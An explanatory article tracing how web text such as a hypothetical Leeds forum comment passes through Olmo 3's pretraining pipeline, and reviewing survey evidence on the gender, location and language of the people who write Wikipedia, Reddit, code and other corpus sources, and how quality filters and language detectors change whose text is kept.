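# Whose text trains language models, and whose values they inherit

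## What is a pretraining corpus, and how does it combine authors?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word comes next. During the first phase of building one, pretraining, developers adjust the program until it is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection of existing writing, called the pretraining corpus. During the second phase, post-training, they turn the result into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and follows instructions. Arguments over whose values an assistant carries usually concern post-training, where a company writes rules and pays people to rate answers. But the model is first trained on the corpus, which millions of people wrote. Few of them knew that their words would be used for training, and nobody chose them to represent anyone else.

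Much of that writing comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, names Common Crawl as one of the main sources. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly copies and archives billions of web pages. In two weeks of August 2026, its software collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Developers add books, computer code and other sources. Few of them publish the resulting corpus, and a company that lets anyone download a finished model may still keep its training text private. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. This makes it possible to trace a piece of writing from its source into the training data, though commercial developers may do some things differently.

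### From a forum comment to a model's weights

Suppose a bus driver in Leeds posts 150 words under a story on a local news site, arguing that the city should close its centre to private cars. Some weeks later, Common Crawl's software saves the whole page, including the story and everyone else's replies, as one document. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) began with 252.6 billion such documents from 104 of Common Crawl's archives.

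The Olmo team's first cleaning cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. It removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A language detector then kept only documents containing English text, so the driver's comment would have been removed if it had been written in Urdu on an Urdu-language site. After the first cleaning, the team deleted exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion documents.

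The team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score. The score came from a classifier, a small program that learns from examples to distinguish two kinds of text. The good examples were chat transcripts and question-and-answer collections, including ELI5, a set of simple explanations written by Reddit users. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. "Quality" here means resemblance to a helpful explanation, so a page of angry comments about traffic may well score low. The team removes low-scoring pages and repeats high-scoring ones. In one of the team's examples, the bottom 40% of the data is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. The driver's comment might appear seven times, once or not at all, depending on the rest of the page.

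To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture that would do best on a set of test tasks. This raised the share of pages about science and software. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Web pages from Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of them, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%.

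Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts every document into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The list for Olmo 3's corpus has 100,278 entries, according to *The COUNT* (2026). The driver's comment becomes a sequence of perhaps 200 numbers. Nothing in the sequence indicates who wrote the comment unless the page gives a name or a place.

Now the comment can train the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list, and the training software compares this forecast with the token that the driver in fact wrote. Say the driver wrote "close the centre to cars". If the model gave "cars" a probability of 0.02 after the first four words, its error at that position, which engineers call the loss, is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would have been about 0.7. For a text of *T* tokens, the total loss is

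$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Calculus gives the direction in which to move each weight so that the loss shrinks, and the software moves all of them a small step that way.

A model trains on the driver's comment in the same step as many other texts. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with seven billion weights, uses a batch of about 4 million tokens for each step, so a comment of 200 tokens makes up one part in 20,000 of its batch. The whole run has nearly a million and a half steps.

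Such a small push leaves a measurable trace for a while. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, in which researchers inserted single copies of documents at known points in training and compared the result with a control run. The model's ability to predict a document jumped just after it trained on the copy. After 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 68% of the peak effect remained, and after 12,000 to 16,000 updates, 19% did. By the end of a long run, little may be left of the driver's exact wording. But the model keeps learning from other people's pages what the comment shares with thousands of others, such as its grammar, its complaints about buses stuck in traffic and its case against cars. A corpus ordinarily combines authors in this way, with what many texts share building up in the model as each individual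 text fades.

Olmo 3 goes through two more training stages before the base model is finished. One of them, midtraining, uses another 100 billion tokens that the team chose to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering. Much of this text is synthetic, meaning that software generated it. One dataset, "Reddit To Flashcards", makes up 5.9% of the midtraining mix and consists of synthetic question-and-answer items. Text by forum writers can thus enter the training data a second time, after another model has reworded it, and language models generate some of the text in a recent corpus.

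### From base model to assistant

Engineers call the model at this point a base model. It continues text and has no particular tendency to treat a question as a request. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico explainer for students and staff, gives an example from Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral. The base model continued the prompt "List three causes of World War I." as a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and posting times for the question and answer, but it didn't list any causes. The post-trained version treats such prompts as instructions. It addresses the user and organizes its answers with headings, bold type and numbered lists.

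Other base models behave the same way. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked pre-medical student. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 added a note about partial credit for good ideas, as if the prompt were the top half of an assignment sheet. This was a sensible guess at how such a document would continue, but it didn't help with Clara's problems.

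Post-training closes this gap. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so it amounts to more pretraining on a small, carefully chosen corpus. Next comes preference optimization, which uses judgments that one answer is better than another to make the better kind of answer more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model. Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics and code, where software can check an answer.

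Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining. But volume is a poor measure of influence, because post-training comes last and directly targets the behaviour that users see.

### Judgments before preferences

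A model trained on many people's text combines their judgments before any rater or developer states a preference.

In the Leeds example, if a thousand comments in the corpus contain the words "closing the centre to cars would be a", and 700 continue with "disaster" and 300 with "relief", a model with no other information about the comments minimises its loss by giving "disaster" a probability of 0.7 and "relief" 0.3. These probabilities summarise what the commenters thought, rather than any view held by the developer, and they give more weight to people who commented more often or on pages that the quality filter favoured. The same thing happens with judgments that hardly look like opinions, such as which facts belong in an account of a strike, or what counts as a rude reply.

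"Combines" is a deliberately weak word here. It does not imply that the combination is fair or that the writers agreed to it. It also does not imply that the base model holds a position on cars, since the same model can produce either comment.

Post-training may not start from a clean slate. In RLHF, a reward model stands in for human raters, and developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, whose values it can inherit. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Meta's Llama differ from those built on Google's Gemma in how they weigh agency against communion, psychologists' terms for a concern with achievement and a concern with other people. The paper also finds that enough preference data can narrow such gaps.

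Most descriptions of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, leave out the writers whose text the corpus combines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that established RLHF as a way to build assistants, has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?". The section first acknowledges that a model's behaviour depends in part on the underlying model and its training data, then discusses the labelers who wrote and ranked answers and the customers who supplied prompts. Its list of stakeholders to consider includes the organization that trains the model, the customers, the end users and the broader population, but has no separate entry for the people who wrote the training text.

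Later accounts often follow the same pattern. In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, the labelers' choices frequently serve as the embodiment of what alignment is for, although the developer's guidelines steer those choices heavily. The University of New Mexico explainer does mention that models reflect the cultural perspectives that dominate the corpus. Yet when it comes to a model's "values", it describes them as largely "the averaged preferences of the people who rated its outputs". On this picture the base model is neutral raw material, something like clay, and values arrive with the raters. (Some social scientists start from the other end and regard language models as social technologies, ways of organizing what many people have already written.)

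There is a decent case for the clay picture. A developer can instruct a labeler and ask a customer what went wrong, but can't consult several million strangers about comments they posted in 2014. And if post-training could give a model any values, the values in the starting material would make no practical difference. Whether post-training can do this is an empirical question, and testing it requires some care about what each piece of evidence is about.

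### Writers, text, base model and assistant

Who wrote the corpus, what it contains, what the base model can imitate, and what the assistant says by default are different things that are easy to confuse. A skew in one does not prove a skew in the next.

The makeup of a corpus's writers does not determine which opinions the corpus expresses. A corpus written mostly by men may not express men's opinions, because some texts, such as repair manuals, express no political opinions, and others report the opinions of other people, as when a reporter in London writes about what voters in Jakarta think. A representative set of writers could also produce an unrepresentative corpus if a quality filter kept calm explanations and removed complaints.

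A base model can also write in support of views that are in the minority in its training text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a forum thread continues requires modelling the people in it, including their goals, dispositions and ways of writing. They call these learned characters personas. So although 700 of the 1,000 commenters in Leeds opposed the closure, a base model given the heading of a cycling campaign's newsletter should go on to argue for the closure. The majority view shows most when the context gives no hint about who is writing. But the model may produce only a caricature of a group that wrote very little.

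The last gap is between the many voices a base model can imitate and the one a user meets. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe post-training as selecting and refining one persona, the Assistant, from the many learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) provides evidence of the gap from a test of factual recall. A base model completing text scored 0.116 higher than its post-trained version answering through a chat interface, and did better on every type of fact. Facts that the base model could recover appeared very rarely in the post-trained version's answers. Opinions may behave differently from facts, but the result is a reason not to treat an assistant's answers as a complete record of what the model absorbed.

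An assistant can also say things by default that few of the writers said. When asked about closing the centre of Leeds to cars, a typical assistant lists considerations for and against and declines to choose, but few people commenting on a local news story write that way. If a survey finds that an assistant's answers resemble those of one group, such as university graduates, the corpus is only one possible source of the resemblance, because the raters may also have been graduates.

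## Who writes the text?

Nobody has a list of the people who wrote a pretraining corpus, and a web page gives its author's gender, age or country only if the author mentioned them. Researchers therefore have to estimate a corpus's author skew, the difference between its writers and a stated population such as all the world's adults, from surveys of a few well-known sites.

Those surveys cover a small part of the text. Wikipedia's contributors are probably the best studied on the web, yet Olmo 3's final mix contained more than a thousand times as much text from Common Crawl as from Wikipedia. Wikipedia matters more than that ratio suggests, since other sites copy and paraphrase it, but even a complete survey of its editors would not show who wrote the shop pages, parish newsletters and used-car forums.

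### Wikipedia's editors

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, surveys them every two years. The latest published results of this survey, *Community Insights*, come from answers collected in March and April 2024. The Foundation invites a sample of active editors across Wikipedia and its sister projects, offers the questions in 29 languages, and weights the replies to correct for differences in response rates between groups.

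Worldwide, 80% of editors in the 2024 survey identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and 4% preferred not to say, according to Wiki Education, a nonprofit that recruits students as editors. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Women make up a slightly larger share of editors in the United States, around 16 to 18%. Among American editors, 3% are Black, compared with 14.2% of the population, and 3.2% are Hispanic or Latino, compared with 19.5%. Invitations for the next wave of the survey, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights 2026*, went out on 16 April 2026, but staff had not started the analysis by late June.

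The available figures on education, country and age are older. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018) found that 85% of contributors had some education beyond secondary school, and that the most active had slightly more education than the rest. According to Wikipedia's summary, a 2011 survey of all its language editions found that 20% of editors lived in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia. India, with 3%, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America. In a worldwide survey in 2008, half of the readers and contributors who responded were 22 or younger.

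Someone who was 22 in 2008 is about 40 now, so that survey is a poor guide to who edits Wikipedia today. It may be a better guide to who wrote the text in the corpus, because that text has accumulated since 2001. A sentence that a German student wrote in 2008 goes into the training data alongside one from last month, unless someone has replaced it. A survey of this year's editors covers only the people who wrote the newest text.

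Some researchers use what editors disclose about themselves instead of a survey. Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, took 80 English articles, half on settled topics and half on politically or culturally controversial ones, and looked up the editors who were most active on each between January 2021 and March 2025. In 14.2% of the resulting 800 article-editor pairs, the editor publicly identified as female. The similarity to the survey's 14% means little, because the other 85.8% includes women who don't disclose their gender. An editor active on several articles could also be counted more than once. Where location data were available, 67.9% of the pairs involved editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

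In June and July 2023, academic researchers ran a much larger survey, using a banner on Wikipedia in eight languages to invite anyone who saw it to answer 200 questions. More than 200,000 people opened the questionnaire, 100,332 began it and 10,576 finished it. Bayer examined the raw data for *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost. He found a somewhat more even gender ratio than in Community Insights, probably mainly because the banner reached readers as well as contributors. Most respondents placed themselves left of centre politically, with a sizeable group at the far right end of the scale. Bayer didn't weight the data by language or anything else, and because about nine in ten people who began the questionnaire abandoned it, the results will over-represent those with time and strong feelings about Wikipedia. The survey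 therefore can't establish what share of Wikipedia's editors are women, or how its editors vote.

### Who answers a survey

A commenter on Bayer's article dismissed the results because the respondents had selected themselves. Bayer replied that nearly all large social surveys are voluntary, and that researchers can measure the resulting bias and partly correct it.

*The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) re-examines the 2008 survey behind the often repeated claim that less than 13% of Wikipedia's contributors are women. The survey also questioned readers, and only 39.9% of the American readers who responded were women. In a representative survey of US adults that the Pew Research Center ran less than two months later, women made up 49.0% of Wikipedia's readers. Women who read Wikipedia had evidently been less willing than men to fill in the 2008 online questionnaire.

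If women who edit are reluctant to the same degree, the editor figures need the same correction. Among the survey's American editors, 17.8% were women. The simplest version of the correction counts each woman 49.0/39.9 times, or about 1.23, and each man 51.0/60.1 times, or about 0.85. Women's share is then

$$\frac{17.8 \times 1.23}{17.8 \times 1.23 + 82.2 \times 0.85} \approx 24\%$$

Hill and Shaw used propensity score estimation, which estimates how likely each kind of person was to respond to a survey, based on several traits including whether they were married, had children or were students. The method then gives more weight to the kinds of people who rarely responded. They estimated that women made up 22.7% of American Wikipedia editors. Their estimate for editors worldwide rose from 12.7% to 16.1%, on the further assumption that the same kinds of people avoid surveys in other countries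 as in the United States.

The correction changes the estimate by a few points, and men remain a large majority. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, describes later studies with better samples, including one that asked a representative sample of US adults whether they had ever contributed. Their estimates differ, but none overturns the conclusion that most editors are men.

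Other traits are harder to measure. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for researchers who study the site's neutrality, points out that most editors use pseudonyms. Some editors announce their politics in boxes on their user pages, but they differ considerably from registered users as a whole. Guessing an editor's politics from the articles they work on is also risky, partly because editors moderate one another over time. One research team worked with the Wikimedia community on a way to send out surveys without annoying people, and got 118 replies from a sample of 500. Even a large poll of the general public finds few editors because they are so rare.

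Outsiders also can't easily check the Foundation's own weighting. In the discussion of Bayer's article, a Foundation employee explained that the Foundation doesn't openly release individual answers to Community Insights because so much of what editors do is public that someone might use it to identify respondents.

### Reddit

Reddit has over 100,000 active discussion forums, where people post under made-up names. The Olmo team used Reddit text both as training data and as a standard for the quality filter.

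The best demographic evidence on Reddit covers only the United States. For *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,022 US adults by web, mail and phone between February and June 2025. Pew drew the sample from home addresses, so that nearly every adult had a chance of selection, and weighted it by gender, race, education and other traits. Tubefilter's *Reddit surges as generation gaps persist in annual survey* (2025) reported that 26% said they "ever use" Reddit. The figure was 37% among men and 15% among women, and it fell from 48% of adults under 30 to 6% of those 65 and over. Since the country has about as many women as men, roughly seven in ten of its adult Reddit users are men.

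The survey has a much better sample than any survey of Wikipedia's editors, but it measures who visits Reddit rather than who writes there. Someone who once read a Reddit thread they found through a search could truthfully answer yes. The survey also leaves out teenagers and everyone outside the United States.

Reddit reported an average of 121.4 million daily users in the last quarter of 2025. About 57% of them, or 68.9 million, were outside the United States, according to Medici List's summary of the company's annual filing. The United States still accounted for the other 43%, though it has only about 4% of the world's people. Its share was presumably higher in earlier years, when users wrote most of the posts now in training corpora, since the international audience grew by 28% in a year and the total by 19%.

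Reddit's numbers count visitors, though, and only visitors with an account can post. The company used to report logged-in and logged-out users separately, which gave an upper limit on how many people could be writing. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said that the distinction is losing its meaning as the product changes, and MarketBeat reports that the company planned to change its user metrics from the third quarter of 2026. Neither Pew's figures nor Reddit's headline figures show the gender or country of the people who write the comments. It is a reasonable guess that most of them are men, unless women who use Reddit post far more than men who do.

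### Programmers, authors and journalists

The people who write code, and web pages about it, are even more predominantly male than Wikipedia's editors. In 2017 GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share their code, surveyed about 5,500 randomly sampled visitors to its open-source projects, and 95% were men and 3% were women. On Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions, more than nine in ten respondents to the 2022 annual survey were men. Both surveys were voluntary, and if women were less likely than men to respond, as they seem to have been on Wikipedia, the true share of women is a little higher. A correction of the size that Hill and Shaw found would raise GitHub's 3% to about 4%.

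About a quarter of respondents to GitHub's survey said they read and wrote English less than very well. Many people who write English on the web learned it as a second or third language and live where few people speak it at home. An English-language corpus is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that its writers grew up speaking English or grew up in the West.

Books and newspaper articles usually carry the writer's name, so researchers can estimate gender by checking first names against public records. The economist Joel Waldfogel used this kind of method and found that women wrote about a fifth of new books published in the United States around 1970 and about half by 2020. This is the clearest exception to the male skew, but its effect on a corpus depends on which books the corpus includes. Older books are out of copyright and easier for developers to use lawfully, but a collection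 of them would lean heavily towards men.

The Global Media Monitoring Project, in which volunteers around the world examine one day's news every five years, found in 2020 that women reported about four in ten stories but were only about a quarter of the people quoted or described in the news. A news report includes quotes that a reporter and an editor have chosen and trimmed, so its byline names only some of the people whose words appear in it.

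Nearly all the scholars who write the academic PDFs have university degrees. These papers were the second-largest source in Olmo 3's training mix, so education may be the largest skew. It gets less attention than gender, perhaps because people expect reference works and research papers to be written by someone with a degree.

### How few people write most of it

All of these figures count people. A corpus consists of words, and some people write far more of them than others.

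Wikipedia and its sister projects have about 265,000 volunteers a month, according to a Wikimedia Foundation count cited in The Signpost (2026). Many of them make one or two small changes. On the English Wikipedia, 35,000 to 40,000 people made five or more edits in a typical month of 2023, down from over 60,000 in April 2007, according to *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (2024), an introduction to Wikipedia editing for mathematicians. The site has nearly seven million articles, or 175 to 200 for each of these regular editors. Mathematics has about 27,000 articles, and about 150 people took part in its editors' main discussion forum in 2023.

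The work is uneven even among regular editors. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) covers edits by 36.5 million users to about 450,000 articles in more than 150 language editions from 2001 to 2024. The articles fall under four kinds of topic: science, cooking, conspiracy theories and subjects of controversy on Wikipedia. The paper measures inequality with a Lorenz curve, which economists use for incomes. Here the curve shows the share of all edits made by the least active 10% of editors, the least active 20% and so on. If everyone edited equally, it would be a straight diagonal line. It falls far below that line because a small group of editors dominates each of the four topics. The same imbalance appears outside these topics.

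Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, credited each word in an English article to the editor who wrote it, and counted the word again every time someone viewed the page. By this measure, the most active 10% of editors wrote 86% of the words that people saw, and the top 0.1% wrote 44%. These shares are nearly twenty years old, and they give extra weight to popular pages, which a training corpus does not do. But they have an advantage over edit counts, which treat a corrected comma and a new 2,000-word article as equal.

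*Global Patterns of Knowledge* finds that on science and cooking, other editors are less likely to undo the changes of highly active contributors. In those topics, these contributors probably account for an even larger share of the finished text than of the edits. But on conspiracy theories and controversies, other editors are more likely to undo their changes.

Writing on social media is similarly concentrated among a few users. In 2021, Pew found that the most active quarter of US adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by US adults. The "90-9-1 rule", a common rule of thumb that the web consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised in 2006, holds that 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% write most of the content. The percentages vary by site and are unsuitable for calculations, but the general pattern very likely holds for a large public forum like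 Reddit.

A site's users are a poor stand-in for its writers. To write a large share of the text, a person has to find the site, make an account, post something, put up with the replies, and keep posting for years. People drop out at every stage, and some groups drop out faster than others. About 63% of Wikipedia's readers in 2023 identified as men, according to a research report from the Wikimedia Foundation. Among editors in 2024, the figure was 80%. Data from 2009 suggest a further drop among the heaviest contributors: women made up only 6% of editors with more than 500 edits, and the average man made twice as many edits as the average woman. If that two-to-one ratio still held and women were 14% of editors, they would make about 7.5% of the edits.

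A headcount of writers can understate the skew in the text, because one writer may supply a thousand times as many words as another. The training objective weights words rather than people, so the more prolific writer can have more influence on the model.

### English-speaking, Western, male, online-active

People who discuss language models often use some version of these four labels to describe who wrote the training text. The evidence for the labels varies a good deal.

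"Online-active" is the safest description of the writers. It is true almost by definition for web text, and in every measurement of who contributes, a small minority does most of the writing.

The label "male" is well supported for Wikipedia, open-source code and American adults who use Reddit, where the gap is too wide for survey bias to explain. It doesn't hold for recent American books. No comparable survey covers the bulk of the web, which includes company pages, recipes, parenting forums and product reviews, so applying the label there means extrapolating from the sites that researchers have studied. Those sites may well be more male than average, since an encyclopedia, a code archive and a forum popular with young men are not a random sample of the web.

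Many corpora are in English because developers select English text, as the Olmo team did with its language detector. "English-speaking" describes the writers less precisely, since more than half of the Wikipedia editors in the 2011 survey contributed in two or more languages.

"Western" has the weakest direct support of the four. Baker and Al Sawadi's 67.9% is a recent figure for location, but it comes from the busiest editors of 80 articles, and its list of regions includes Japan, so "rich countries" would be a more accurate label. Psychologists use a similar category, WEIRD, for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most of the participants in their experiments. Reddit's figures divide visitors into American and foreign, which groups Canadians with Filipinos. In a web crawl, a page's address may indicate where a company registered the site, which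 can be far from where the author lives. Writers in rich countries are very likely heavily overrepresented in English corpora, because people there had more internet access when much of the text was written, but no one has measured by how much.

### Who is absent

The largest missing group is people who are not online. In 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, estimated that about 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of the world's population, did not use the internet. Most are poor, and most live in low- and middle-income countries. A corpus may contain a great deal that aid agencies, journalists and governments wrote about them, but almost nothing they wrote themselves.

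Many others are online but write little that a crawler can collect. They send voice messages, talk in private WhatsApp groups, or read and never post. Others speak a language with a small written record. The world has about 7,000 living languages, and Wikipedia has editions in fewer than 400. Speakers of many more are building test editions, which the Wikimedia Foundation's research report found far outnumber the editions with their own sites. Having many speakers doesn't guarantee much text either. Among the 20 most widely spoken languages, the report found large mismatches between the number of speakers and the number of articles.

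The surveys have the same gap in coverage as the corpus. Community Insights is offered in 29 languages, including Catalan, Finnish and Hebrew, but none native to sub-Saharan Africa. An editor of the Hausa or Yoruba Wikipedia can take part only by answering in another language, such as English or French, so the survey is least likely to reach the editors about whom the least is known.

The amount of text in a language can now grow without more of its speakers writing. Reddit offers machine translation in 35 languages and has translated about a billion posts, so a page in Portuguese may contain an opinion that someone in Ohio wrote in English.

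## How does curation change whose text counts?

Developers decide how much of the web's text a model trains on, so a group that writes a tenth of that text may supply much more or much less than a tenth of a corpus. Olmo 3's pipeline largely follows the one that *OLMo* (2024) describes for Dolma, the corpus of the family's first model, but also repeats favoured pages.

Differences between groups multiply from one step to the next. Roughly,

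$$\text{share of corpus} \propto \text{words written} \times \text{fraction crawled} \times \text{fraction kept} \times \text{average copies}$$

If four filters in a row each keep 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's, about 66% of the first group's pages and 41% of the second's survive. If both groups wrote the same amount, the first group then has 60% more text in the corpus.

### What the crawler collects

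Common Crawl doesn't copy the whole web. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) treats each archive, with its 2 to 3 billion addresses, as a sample. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Stefan Baack (2024) found that the crawler prioritizes domains that many other sites link to, so it is more likely to miss communities with little presence online.

Small sites still supply most of the text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ranked domains by how well other sites link to them. In August 2026, the top 1% of domains supplied about 29% of the pages with usable text. The rest came from the other 99%, which included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

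English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 archive (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*). Turkish had 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly older page shares with each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column below shows page share divided by speaker share.

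| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has about thirteen times as many pages per speaker as Arabic, but Japanese and German have more per speaker than English. These figures are based on shares of pages, and a language with longer pages would have a larger share of the tokens.

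It is hard to tell how much of the lean towards English comes from the web and how much from the crawler. W3Techs, a firm that surveys websites, found English on 49.6% of them in July 2026, which suggests the web itself leans towards English. But OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, and a count that gives each site one language misses the other versions. Common Crawl accepts some of the blame. In *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl* (2024), its researcher Pedro Ortiz Suarez wrote that the data had "always been biased towards English content" and invited speakers of other languages to suggest sites to crawl.

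A developer who wants an English corpus then discards everything that a language detector doesn't label as English, or about six pages in ten.

### The idea of quality

Developers first chose good web pages by relying on other people's judgment. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, roughly three more votes for than against. Reddit's users decided which other people's writing the model learned from. For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI trained a classifier to find pages in Common Crawl that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, so the voters' preferences also influenced the selection of millions of pages that none of them had seen.

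In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that classifier and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. School papers are a good test because the writers are about the same age and work in the same genre. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas, scored higher. Those papers may also have been better edited, so the result doesn't prove that the classifier penalised students for their dialect or background. The researchers also found that on other kinds of text, the classifier's scores didn't match factual accuracy or literary acclaim, though one might expect a measure of quality to do so.

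In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to websites in general. They searched 24 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million sites with a page where the owners describe themselves, usually at an address containing "about" or "bio". They used this page to learn about the writer, and ran the filters on one other page chosen at random from each site.

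The researchers inferred topics by sorting the self-descriptions into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. They identified roles with a model trained on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise when people say what they are, as in "I am a designer". The model found at least one role on 77.7% of the pages by individuals. To infer location, they used software to match place names to a gazetteer and labelled each site with the country mentioned most often. In a manual check, 91% of these country labels were correct. The researchers didn't infer race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

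The researchers reproduced ten filters from published models. Four were classifiers that gave higher scores to pages resembling a reference collection. A fifth measured how well a small model trained on Wikipedia could predict a page's text. The sixth was a set of hand-written rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which remove pages with too much repetition, too many symbols or too few common English words. The last four were language detectors. For most filters, the researchers looked at whose pages scored in the top and bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would fall in each band.

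| What the classifier treats as good text | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mixture | correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) | home inspector (33%), realtor (24%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | game developer (43%), game designer (39%) | home inspector (31%), residential specialist (27%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) | quilter (25%), home inspector (24%) |
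| Wikipedia | laureate (35%), soprano (33%) | wedding planner (21%), home inspector (20%) |

Each of the 780 roles appeared on at least 1,000 sites, so chance can't explain gaps this large. The classifiers largely measure subject matter. Few Wikipedia articles resemble a home inspector's page, even if the page is accurate and well written. In a regression that included topic, region, length and whether the owner was a person or an organization, many topics had stronger effects on the quality scores than any other variable. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored lower, though the relationship was small.

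Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', though the researchers had guessed that organizations, with editors and budgets, would do better. Contrary to their expectations, they also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP.

Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages in the women's fashion cluster and 19% in the law cluster. Lucy and colleagues read some pages from heavily filtered clusters and found lists of product names and specifications, which few people would miss. But jewellery designers and illustrators also lost about 40% of their pages, probably because much of their work is in pictures.

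The language detectors disadvantaged writers in Asia most. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages had Chinese and English side by side, and others were entirely English but contained many local names that the software misidentified as another language. This disadvantage persisted when the researchers controlled for topic and length. They had already discarded any page that an earlier detector scored below 0.5 for English, so *AboutMe* probably understates how much English from Asia a real pipeline loses.

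The study tested each filter alone, but developers apply several in sequence. It also predates classifiers like Olmo 3's, which detects text that resembles helpful explanations. Such a classifier presumably favours teachers and technical writers, but the published results can't confirm this.

### African American Language

Filters can also respond to the variety of English a person writes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language (AAL), a variety with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. They used a classifier developed on tweets to identify AAL documents. The share of these documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a baseline corpus that keeps only educational pages.

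Black people make up about 14% of the US population, but AAL's expected share of a corpus isn't 14%, because many Black people don't speak it, those who do often write in mainstream English, and much of the text comes from other countries. Nobody has established what a proportionate share would be, but 0.007% is hard to defend as proportionate.

The true shares may be even lower. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had found in C4, a Google corpus made from Common Crawl. They saw features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23.0% of those rated above 90%. Many of the others rated above 90% were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

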